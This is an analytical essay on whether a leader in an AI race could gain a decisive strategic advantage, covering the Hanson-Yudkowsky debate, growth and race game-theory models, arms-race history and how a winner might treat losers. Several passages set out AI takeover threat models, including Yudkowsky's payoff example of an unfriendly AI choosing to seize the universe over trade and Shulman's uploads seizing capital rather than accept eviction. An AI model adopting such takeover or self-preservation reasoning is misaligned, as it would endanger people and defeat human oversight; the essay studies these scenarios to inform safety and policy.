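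rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. If the AI does more of the work of improving itself as it gets smarter, optimisation power rises, and the takeoff speeds up unless recalcitrance rises as well.

If the leader is six months ahead and the takeoff lasts two days, the leader finishes almost six months before its rival begins. If the takeoff lasts twenty years, the rival begins when only 2.5% of the leader's takeoff time has passed, and many projects will be under way together. According to a blog summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), Bostrom thought that a project with the only strongly superintelligent machine for a few months could stop every competitor and establish a singleton.

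The argument is fairly convincing if the takeoff is fast, but whether it will be fast is disputed. In the comments on KatjaGrace's post about the chapter, Grace noted that before an AI contributes most of its own improvement, the rest of the world contributes most of it. During that period, the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast as the AI. According to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, a small project with a budget of a billion dollars would still be smaller than the world's armed forces if it became 1,000 times as productive, and would produce only a modest fraction of world output if it became 10,000 times as productive.

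Another reader objected that the team needn't outproduce the world if it could take control of a small but crucial part, such as the main armies, or steal. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its property confiscated than to get away with stealing everyone else's. He did see one route to a decisive advantage, a sudden change in what resources are worth. If the ability to do AI research abruptly became most of the world's wealth, a company with 0.01% of all resources could end up with 90%. Without rapid change of some kind, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

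The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed with that last point. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* states the common view he wanted to refute, that growth will be continuous, many projects will share it through trade and theft, and coalitions will form against any frontrunner. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he replied that technological leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common and that an AI project might hold one for several years. If capability doubles every four months, a 0.3-year lead makes the leader a little under twice as capable as its follower, and a three-year lead makes it 512 times as capable.

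His answer therefore depends on the long end of the range, and on whether a company can keep its secrets. He argued that nobody gained a decisive advantage in the Industrial Revolution because spies and imitators had decades to steal ideas from a whole economy, whereas a company could keep its ideas to itself for the few months or years an AI takeoff would last. A short takeoff leaves imitators less time, but copying has also become faster, and his argument fails if a rival can copy a model in weeks.

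### Outgrowing the world without attacking it

A country might pull far ahead if its economy grew faster than everyone else's for long enough, even without a secret weapon or a sudden jump in intelligence. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from Kenneth Pomeranz's history of how Europe and China diverged economically, and ends with what President Trump is doing to keep America ahead in AI. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines how such a divergence might happen. He calls his conclusions speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would intervene by force.

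Differences in growth rates compound quickly. Suppose two economies start out equal, and A doubles every year while B doubles every two years. After *t* years, the gap between them is:

gap = 2^(t/1 − t/2) = 2^(t/2)

In ten years A grows 1,024-fold and B grows 32-fold, so A ends up 32 times as large as B and produces 97% of their combined output. This gap widens every year, unlike the gap from a fixed delay.

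Davidson's reason for expecting different rates is that AI and robots would let a country turn output into more workers. The extra workers produce more output, which pays for still more workers, so growth itself keeps speeding up. He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and *k* (a different quantity from Yudkowsky's) sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Take two economies that begin with 60% and 40% of the total and do not trade, and set *k* at 0.001. They start by growing at 6% and 4% a year.

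| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the divergence happens in the last two years. By the final row the larger economy doubles every six weeks, and a few weeks later the equation gives infinite output, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. If some limit stopped growth from accelerating after year 10, the larger economy would have gained only nine percentage points. The argument therefore depends on growth becoming extremely fast. Davidson finds it plausible that both machines and the work they do could one day double in weeks, but he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

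Countries that trade freely grow as a unit. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if it went alone, the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. To pull ahead alone, a country needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States above that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar gain would put America at about 70%. (A 25% share can't rise eightfold, so the figure makes sense only if the ratio of American output to everyone else's does, from 1:3 to 8:3.) Hanson judged Britain's gains to be small, but he was comparing it with its Western European neighbours. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output and could try to pull ahead as a bloc.

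### What could hold the leader back

Hanson's objection about self-sufficiency applies here too, since no country can make advanced chips alone. The United States would have to rediscover everything known to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the chips. Davidson replies that withdrawing from trade may still be worthwhile. If it cut everyone's output by two thirds, a country that produced more than half of the total would still do so. That country would soon recover if its economy doubled every year or every week. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate a better deal.

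This reply assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. Suppose the leader starts with 70% of world output but depends more on foreign parts than foreigners depend on it, so its output falls to a fifth of its earlier level while theirs falls only to half. The leader then produces 14% of the original world total and the others produce 15%, so it has lost its majority. The country that leads in software may be in this position if the factories are elsewhere.

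Davidson worries more about copying. Followers can adopt in a few years what took the leader decades to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He notes that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model and a single graph of the model's performance were enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Robots and chips may be even harder to protect, because a rival only needs to get one and take it apart.

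Trade would spread the technology further. American AI might tell workers in Germany how to build better robots, which would then build the next generation there. If several American companies competed to sell the advice, most of the gains might go to the Germans, though a company without competitors could charge much more. Washington could forbid such sales, but its own companies would lose a lot of money and Chinese rivals might take the business. Davidson therefore thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks an American-led bloc that extends today's limits on chip exports is most likely to make that effort. A small group that had seized power might also do so.

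A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects secrets to be much safer if AIs do all the research, because no human employee would know anything worth leaking and no human spy could join the team. The commenter thinks that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow the world, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. That would weaken Davidson's main objection while software kept improving rapidly. But if software reached its limits while factories still had years of growth ahead, followers would have time to obtain equally good AI and build their own factories.

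If a bloc outgrew the rest of the world, a smaller group within it might then outgrow the other members. Among 100 people with equal wealth, 51 could leave the other 49 behind, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc with a strong common ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent it from splitting.

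Even a temporary lead could have permanent effects if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the solar system would keep that share even after everyone else caught up technologically. It is less clear whether a country with 60% of output could claim far more than 60% of the solar system, and Davidson leaves the question open.

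Davidson also considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a rival caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of this capital. If the company began with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AI can do most human work, and at that rate the same growth would take nine years. He later added that a burst of progress in AI software might shorten this. Throughout, the company would have to keep its own government from intervening, and the government would have strong security reasons to step in before a private firm acquired that much industrial power.

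## The case that fear of total war decides how losers are treated

A government that expects to lose everything to a rival has little reason to respect the rival's property. Hanson warned that this fear could turn a technological race into a total war, whatever the size of the gap. In a total war, a state seeks complete victory and treats its own factories and workers as part of its army and the enemy's as targets. The idea took shape during the First World War, when governments directed whole economies towards the fighting, and the German general Erich Ludendorff made it the title of a 1935 book. Real wars approach this extreme to different degrees, and the Second World War came closest. In January 1943 Franklin Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender, and a few weeks later Joseph Goebbels asked a crowd in Berlin whether it wanted total war. Even then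 some limits survived, and the armies in Europe hardly used their large stocks of poison gas on the battlefield.

### From a new technology to a total war

Hanson made his argument in "Total Tech Wars", a post of 29 November 2008 in his exchange with Yudkowsky. He was answering Yudkowsky's story of a country that wins the race to create uploads by one day, and Shulman's suggestion that a state with obedient uploads could disarm the world's dictatorships or create a singleton by force.

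Hanson began with ordinary technologies, which usually make the world richer but benefit some people more than others and leave some worse off. Inventors may own patents, and people who foresee a technology's effects can invest early. Anyone can therefore describe a new technology's arrival as a conflict between winners and losers.

People can also describe any conflict as a total war. If they believe their opponents want complete victory, surrender is unacceptable, and one side's gain is always the other's loss, they may conclude that they must never cooperate and must limit dissent and luxury at home. Such a war can go on for a long time without any shooting. One side might spend years building up its economy, or wait while others wear its enemy down, and turn its wealth into weapons only for a final attack.

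Hanson then claimed that a total war "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". Taken literally, this is too strong, because a group can be wrong about its opponents. But a group that acts on the belief stops trading, hides its research and arms itself. This gives its opponents good reason to do the same, so a belief that was false at first may become true.

A big new technology makes this more likely because it makes the outcome of an existing conflict less certain, which gives hope to whoever is behind and frightens whoever is ahead. Each side may then see the contest over the technology as decisive, refuse to share any of it, and silence people at home who disagree.

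Hanson accepted that a group could become enormously rich if it made the last breakthrough in uploading when computers were already cheap. He thought its next steps would depend on how it saw its situation. If it believed it was in a total war, it might refuse to cooperate with anyone and use its breakthrough to build an overwhelming military advantage. If it saw itself as a business, it would seek profits for its shareholders. Hanson pointed out that most conflicts in our society take place within "systems of peace and property", where winners rarely hurt others much by spending what they have won. He hoped upload companies would let themselves depend on one another because each expected the others to do the same.

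Hanson's alternative depends on enforcement as well as expectations. A company respects its competitors' property partly because a court can force it to, and the court relies on a state stronger than any company. States racing each other have no such authority above them, and a company that had become stronger than its own government wouldn't either. The alternative is therefore more convincing if the gap stays moderate. If the gap is severe, the losers need some other reason to expect the leader to follow the rules.

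Hanson argued that people should stay open to evidence that powerful groups see a technology as a total war, but shouldn't treat mere discussion of the possibility as strong evidence. He added that they should avoid talking in ways that others could reasonably take as a sign of their own intentions.

### Is a plan to take over the world a declaration of war?

Yudkowsky objected to the name as well as the argument. He had planned to call the scenario "winner take all", and he thought "total tech war" was combative enough to provoke violence by itself. He suggested that if loose talk was dangerous, Hanson was now the one doing it. He added that he had tried hard to reduce conflict by proposing AI goals that altruistic people with opposed politics could all support.

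His main objection was that the option to dominate comes from the cliffs he expected in AI progress, so a gentler name would not remove it. He had already told Hanson that having the option does not mean using it against anyone.

Yudkowsky then asked Hanson what he would do if he came to believe in large, sudden jumps in capability. Hanson answered that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight to win, or failing that, to help those who most shared his values win. Yudkowsky thought someone who believed in such jumps should first ask how to avoid a total war. He mentioned binding agreements that the parties could enforce by inspecting each other's source code or by constant monitoring. He also mentioned regulation to slow AI down, though without endorsing it.

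Hanson held to his central point that if someone tells the world they are building an AI and plan for it to take over, that sounds like "a declaration of total war on the rest of the world". He accepted that the builders might feel forced into this because other projects had the same plan, and that they might seek the largest possible coalition. He said he might even join it, given Yudkowsky's assumptions.

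Yudkowsky denied that Hanson's definition fitted him. He said that he shopped at supermarkets, so he obviously didn't see every dealing with the world as a fight over a fixed prize, and that he approved of both dissent and luxury. He also thought that somebody in a total war should stab someone at some point. Hanson replied that a human who steps on an ant may not be trying very hard, but the ant might well see it as total war. He added that the human could be in serious trouble if he showed that he meant to squash the ant and had badly underestimated its ability to retaliate.

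Yudkowsky was right that the ability to dominate is not an act of war. Hanson's warning still holds, though, because other governments must decide how to respond before they can find out whether the builders are kind. The warning applies most strongly if Hanson was also right that the AI could not easily take over the world, because its builders would then have provoked opponents who can still hit back.

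### How enmity affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides a small model for calculating how much hostility makes a race dangerous, which Hanson did not. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

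What a team stands to lose depends on its enmity *e*, which measures how much worse it rates a rival's success than its own.

| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It builds a safe AI first | 1 |
| A rival builds a safe AI first | 1 − *e* |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

If enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, which is close to the belief that Hanson saw behind total war. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer the disaster.)

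Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same choice, and if they all pick the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ from its better chance of winning.
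3. With probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. This costs it ε/*n*.

If the gain is larger than the cost, the team cuts corners. If it is smaller, the team adds precautions. The teams have no reason to change their safety level when the two are equal, so that *se*/μ = 1/*n*. Solving for *s* gives:

s = μ / (en), or 1 if μ / (en) is greater than 1

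This result, which Armstrong and colleagues report, is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. For example, if two teams have a spread of capability (μ) of 0.5 and enmity of 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.25. Each team wins half the time and succeeds in a quarter of its wins, for an average payoff of 0.125. If one team cuts its safety to 0.15, it wins 68% of the time, but its average payoff falls to 0.102. If it instead raises its safety to 0.35, it wins 32% of the time and its average payoff is 0.112.

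*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) expresses the average payoff as *s*/*n* + (1 − *e*)*s*(*n* − 1)/*n*. The result for the same two teams with less enmity is below.

| Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster | Each team's payoff | Payoff if both chose complete safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 |

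In the first row, each team ends up with a quarter of what it could have had if both had been careful, judged by its own hostile standards. More teams make this worse. With five teams and an enmity of 1, safety drops to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

The model does not include how the winner treats the losers, but teams' expectations about that treatment affect the payoff from losing, 1 − *e*. A team that expects the winner to respect its property and share the gains has less to fear from losing, so its enmity is lower. A believable promise of good treatment could therefore make the race safer before anyone has won. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

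The results are much less encouraging if the teams know more. For the same two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 83% | 78% | 73% |
| Everyone's capability | 83% | 67% | 42% |

In the middle row, reducing enmity by three quarters removes only ten percentage points of risk. Weaker teams take fewer precautions in that version, so a team that becomes more careful often loses to a weaker, less careful rival. Real AI companies know quite a lot about their own abilities and something about their competitors', so they are probably closer to the two lower rows, where friendlier relations help but are not enough.

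*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, questions the earlier model's assumptions that the team with the better score always wins, however small its lead, and that only the winner's AI can do harm. When luck could affect who won in their model, making capabilities public was often safer than keeping them private, because teams that found themselves far apart competed less. Enmity still increased the risk whatever the teams knew. It did most harm when a small advantage almost guaranteed victory, and when much of the danger came from the losers' AI.

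The draft also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap between the competitors raises the risk of disaster if they are bitter enemies and lowers it if they are not.

### When expectations about a rival matter

These models take enmity as given, whereas Hanson thought each side's expectations could create the war. Whether he was right depends on what a country would do if it trusted its rival to hold back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines this question. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

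Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the second receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability *x*, which is below one half. A country whose rival keeps to the normal pace therefore gains from accelerating if:

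(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose that being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, *x* is 0.25 and the danger reduces each country's payoff by 1. The left side is then 2. If both countries keep to the normal pace, each can expect 6. A country that accelerates alone can expect 7 and leaves its rival with 3, and if both accelerate, each can expect 5. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because a country gains by racing even if it is certain its rival will not.

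Now suppose the loser can expect decent treatment, so being second is worth 8. If both countries keep to the normal pace, each can expect 9. Accelerating alone yields only 8.5, so a country that trusts its rival to keep to the normal pace has no reason to race. A country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate too, since it then gets 8 instead of 7.5. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because racing and keeping to the normal pace are both stable when both countries do the same, and which one happens depends on what each country expects of the other.

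Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy can therefore happen only in the second kind of game, where losing is tolerable enough, or the danger large enough, that a false belief can start a race neither side wanted. In the first kind, losing is so bad that states race even without a mistaken belief about each other's intentions. In the example, changing only how well the loser expected to live turned one game into the other.

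Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, with some chance of arrival each round. The first country to break an agreement may then lose years of benefits from cooperation. Restraint is easier to maintain if AGI seems distant and if careful development brings larger benefits in the meantime. In the example with a loser's payoff of 2, suppose the countries commit to one pace until AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10% per round, the normal pace needs to yield only 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must yield 1 more. An agreement may therefore become harder to keep as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues add that countries need ways to check each other's behaviour, because they cannot punish a breach they don't see.

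The RAND model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, June 2026) has a gloomier starting point. The United States and China can sabotage each other, and both choose to, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. In this model, repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of striking first all make the two countries more competitive. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse of AI or its spread to others. In both RAND models, restraint therefore depends heavily on a shared fear of the technology.

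Some models come close to assuming their conclusion. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus the rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient. Slowing down for safety lowers a country's security by this measure, so both countries cut safety to the minimum. But the measure has no term for a disaster. Even a country with no rivalry would lose security by slowing down, because its own capability would grow less. The result shows what happens if governments care only about capability, not whether they do.

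Firms may similarly settle into one of two stable patterns, racing or keeping to a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment. It was written after Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. In the model, the danger depends on how far the leading firm's AI has moved beyond what safety research can handle. A slower pace is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and firms are more patient. But racing remains a possible equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

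*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives numbers for a comparable game. Two players who always develop safely earn 59 each. A player who always develops unsafely earns 121.6 against a safe opponent and 68 against another unsafe one, but only if no disaster wipes out the winnings. A safe player with an unsafe opponent earns 5.4. If the chance of disaster is below 51.5%, both play unsafely, and if it is above 92.1%, both play safely. In between, either pattern is stable. At 70%, unsafe play earns an average of 36.5 against a safe opponent, less than the 59 from playing safely, and 20.4 against an unsafe opponent, more than the 5.4 from playing safely.

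Hanson's warning applies over a wide range, but only if the risk is high and the players know it. Many people who want to race put the chance of disaster far below 51.5%. With these payoffs, talking more gently about the race would not change their best choice.

### How often arms races ended in war

Past arms races offer some evidence about whether such rivalries lead to war. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted curves to each side's military spending before the dispute and multiplied the two growth rates, so that the result would be high only if both sides had been arming quickly. By this measure, 28 of the disputes followed an arms race, and 23 of those became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

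Diehl (1983), in a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, raised serious doubts. Wallace had not published his index, and Diehl could not reproduce it. Because the index multiplied growth rates, it could be high even when only one side was arming fast. Wallace had also split the two world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each pair separately, including the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the wider war was already years old. Diehl recoded the disputes from 1816 to 1970 and found no clear relationship between arms races and escalation.

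Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested whether these choices explained the disagreement by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. She found that arms races made escalation to war more likely in every combination. Removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table includes one of her tests, which used Diehl's measure on a larger set of disputes.

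| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |

Sample's estimate deserves the most weight because it uses more cases than the others and holds up when the method changes. Diehl had only 13 disputes that followed arms races, so one more war would have raised the share that became wars from 23% to 31%. Even in Sample's test, about three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars.

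It is also unclear how much of the difference the arms races caused. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for research into whether the connection is direct, indirect or spurious. If two countries arm because they claim the same province and then fight over it, stopping the arms race might not have prevented the war. Later researchers used long-standing rivalry as a sign of hostile motives behind a build-up. Nioutsikos objects that this does not explain how rivalry turns a build-up into a race, and says the debate has reached a stalemate.

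All these figures come from samples of disputes, so they leave out arms races that never led to one. They support the modest claim that states which arm against each other are more likely to fight when they quarrel. But they measure spending, not whether either side believed it was in a total war, so they cannot show whether fear of total war was the reason.

### The missile gap

The United States once entered a race partly because it overestimated its opponent. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American officials feared that it would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union,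 American intelligence estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers for such missiles. Historians usually put the real number at about four, and the United States already had more.

The race continued after the correction. The United States deployed about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and by around 1970 the Soviet Union had more than a thousand long-range missiles of its own. The false belief was not the only cause. Military services wanted new weapons, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed Soviet leaders their own weakness. But the episode fits Hanson's account fairly well, because the United States armed against a Soviet missile force that hardly existed, and the Soviet Union then built one.

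The wartime race for the atomic bomb followed a similar pattern. Emery and colleagues write that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. He privately urged the American government to delay until scientists had made more calculations and tests. The project's scientists showed that such a fire was improbable, though some worry remained until the first test. Emery and colleagues attribute the government's preference for speed partly to uncertainty about how far Germany had got. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing.

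Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and judge it the same way, which was not true in either case. A government that overestimates its rival may think it is in a race it must win when the rival is barely competing. Better information can correct the mistake, as information from the satellites did, but by then factories, budgets and careers may depend on the race continuing.

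The missile gap is also evidence against the more alarming version of Hanson's claim. Many people on both sides believed that the other wanted complete victory, but the two governments did not fight each other directly. They kept trading a little, negotiated, and later signed agreements to limit their weapons. Fear of total war produced a costly and dangerous race without producing the war. (Nuclear weapons probably had a lot to do with this, and an AI race might lack an equally clear deterrent.)

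### Talk of an AI race, and rivals who do want to win

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applied a similar worry to AI. They argued that a real race could push developers to neglect safety and could increase the risk of conflict. Even if no race was under way, talking about one could discourage the cooperation and careful discussion that AI needs, and could help start a race. They suggested describing AI as a shared project for the common good. They relied on argument and examples, and did not measure how much rhetoric changes what governments do.

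In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether racing makes sense even for a country that cares only about itself. They reject the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that supporters of racing may overestimate its benefits and overlook how a country that accelerates to protect its lead makes its opponents more likely to race.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because they feared falling behind even more. If several projects are racing, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. The officials' trade-off resembles the high-enmity case in Armstrong's model, where both teams accept a 75% chance of disaster because losing to the other would be just as bad.

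In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect stability to come from the threat of preventive attack on any project that tries to dominate.

The most serious objection to Hanson is that some rivals do mean to dominate. In the 1930s, people who thought Hitler's Germany had limited aims were badly wrong, and treating it as an ordinary competitor gave it time to arm. Kinder words do not protect a country from such an opponent. Hanson accepted this in principle, since he asked people to stay open to evidence of hostile intentions, but good evidence is hard to recognise.

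Public statements about AI are often poor evidence. Emery and colleagues, like many other writers, quote Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark to students that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". In the same talk, he said that it would be undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge. That promise may have been worthless, but the famous remark was a prediction about what whoever leads in AI could do, not a plan for Russia to do it.

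American statements look no more reassuring to China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Supporters want democracies to build superintelligent AI first and use the advantage to protect themselves from authoritarian states. They may sincerely see this plan as defensive, but a Chinese official has reason to see it as a bid for dominance, much as Hanson predicted in his argument with Yudkowsky.

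The payoffs in the 2026 experiment show roughly how much suspicion justifies racing. If unsafe play has a 70% chance of causing disaster, a player who thinks the opponent is at least 40% likely to play safely should also play safely. If the chance of disaster is 60%, the player needs to be about 68% confident that the opponent will play safely. If it is below 51.5%, no amount of confidence justifies playing safely. The right response to a possibly hostile rival therefore depends as much on how dangerous the technology is as on the rival's character.

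A country can also prepare for a hostile rival without trying to get ahead of it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI systems more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They say this strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. If such defences worked, coming second would be less frightening, and fewer states would have a reason to treat the race as a total war. But if a nervous rival mistook the defences for preparations to attack, it would have more reason to treat the race that way.

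## The case that the winner's values decide how losers are treated

If a winner becomes so strong that nobody can punish it, the losers' safety depends on what it wants. Yudkowsky argued this on 30 November 2008 in "Singletons Rule OK", his answer to Hanson's post on total war. In the comments on that post, he had described the choice facing an AI that doesn't care about people and has just gained a decisive lead:

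| The AI's option | Value to the AI |
|---|---|
| Share its technology and trade | 10 |
| Take over the universe | 1,000 |

Yudkowsky invented the figures to illustrate how tempted the AI would be. They measure how much it wants each outcome. If a failed attempt is worth nothing to it, it should try to take over whenever its chance of success is above 1%. It need not hate people to kill them. A machine that wanted only to make as many paper clips as possible would use people's atoms along with everything else.

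Hanson expected self-interest to keep the rich and powerful from destroying others on a whim, as it always had. Yudkowsky asked him whether an unfriendly AI with sole access to nanotechnology would take over the world. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had not defined "unfriendly", but said the AI would take over if the word meant that it saw itself in a total war. But the paper-clip machine would have reason to take over whenever it gained more from taking than from trading, even if it didn't see itself in a war.

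The AI's incentive to seize everything therefore depends heavily on the value of trade. If trade were worth 990, the AI would gain little by seizing everything. Shulman, in an exchange included in Hanson and Yudkowsky, explains why trade might be worth very little. Powerful groups have often spared weaker ones in order to trade with them or tax them. That reason disappears if the weaker group's labour is worth less than the cost of keeping its members alive and the winner has better uses for their resources.

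The gains from trade explain why a winner might deal with people whose property it respects, but not why it would respect their property. Economists usually argue that even a far more productive country gains by trading with a less productive one. Suppose a family earns 5 a year from a field and a machine could earn 50 from it. A family that owns the field can rent it to the machine's owner for 20, and both are better off. But if nobody enforces the family's ownership, the machine's owner can take the field and save the rent.

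### The alternative to a single winner

Yudkowsky thought a benign winner was possible, and he found a future without any authority at the top "obviously abhorrent". If many independent powers could attack one another, they would spend much of their wealth on defence. Without a common system of property rights in space, they might also race to grab its resources, and whoever grabbed fastest and wasted most would end up with most of them. Hanson himself had described this race in a 1998 paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. A universal ban on slavery would also need some means of enforcement everywhere, and Yudkowsky's worst fear was that without it someone could torture enormous numbers of simulated minds in a distant star system and defend it against every rescuer.

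This is a good argument for a common authority, but nobody has to win a race to create one. Yudkowsky said that if AI improved too slowly for anyone to take over, he would try to get uploads to set up a shared constitution under the control of a majority vote. Hanson accepted that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind, but he was wary of the total war it might take to create one. The method also matters to the losers, who could insist on protections if they negotiated a constitution before giving up their weapons, but could only ask for them after losing a race.

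### Whose values count

The winner could be the AI itself or the people who control it. If its builders cannot control it, their politics hardly matter. Yudkowsky complained about amateur projects that planned to give an AI the founder's preferred politics, such as libertarianism or social democracy. He expected a project with that little skill to destroy the world whatever its founder intended. *Panda vs. Eagle*, an essay favouring American cooperation with China, also warns that AGI may not be controllable. If so, rushing to ensure that the right country builds it first could be a serious mistake.

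If some people can control the AI, its obedience endangers everyone else. Shulman made this point in an objection to Hanson's picture of an economy where uploads do most of the work for little more than it costs to run them, while humans live off their capital. When the skills of a group of uploads become obsolete, its owners or landlords evict it from its hardware. Shulman asked why millions of clever workers would accept this when they could use their numbers and weapons to take the humans' capital. If they were obedient enough to accept their own destruction, they would also be obedient enough to conquer the world for whoever commanded them.

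Hanson doubted that anyone could assemble such a loyal force, because companies would choose people to upload for their sanity and earning power, and copies of one person might quarrel as twins do. Shulman replied that a project could test copies exhaustively and regularly restore them from old data to keep their loyalties from drifting. His answer seems stronger now, because AI developers already run many identical copies of one model and can go back to an earlier version. But he left out a third possibility, an AI that respects property and obeys the law but refuses to help anyone overthrow the government. A large part of the problem is whether developers can build such an AI and whether its owners will let them.

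### The cost of generosity

A winner that cared only a little about the losers might still treat them well, because doing so could take only a tiny share of its income. If its income grew to 100 times the size of today's world economy, one percent of it would equal that whole economy. Divided equally, that is about $14,000 a year for every person alive today, far more than most people in poor countries have now.

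| Growth in the winner's income | Share equal to the old world economy | Time needed if income doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50% | 1 year |
| 10-fold | 10% | 3.3 years |
| 100-fold | 1% | 6.6 years |
| 1,000-fold | 0.1% | 10 years |

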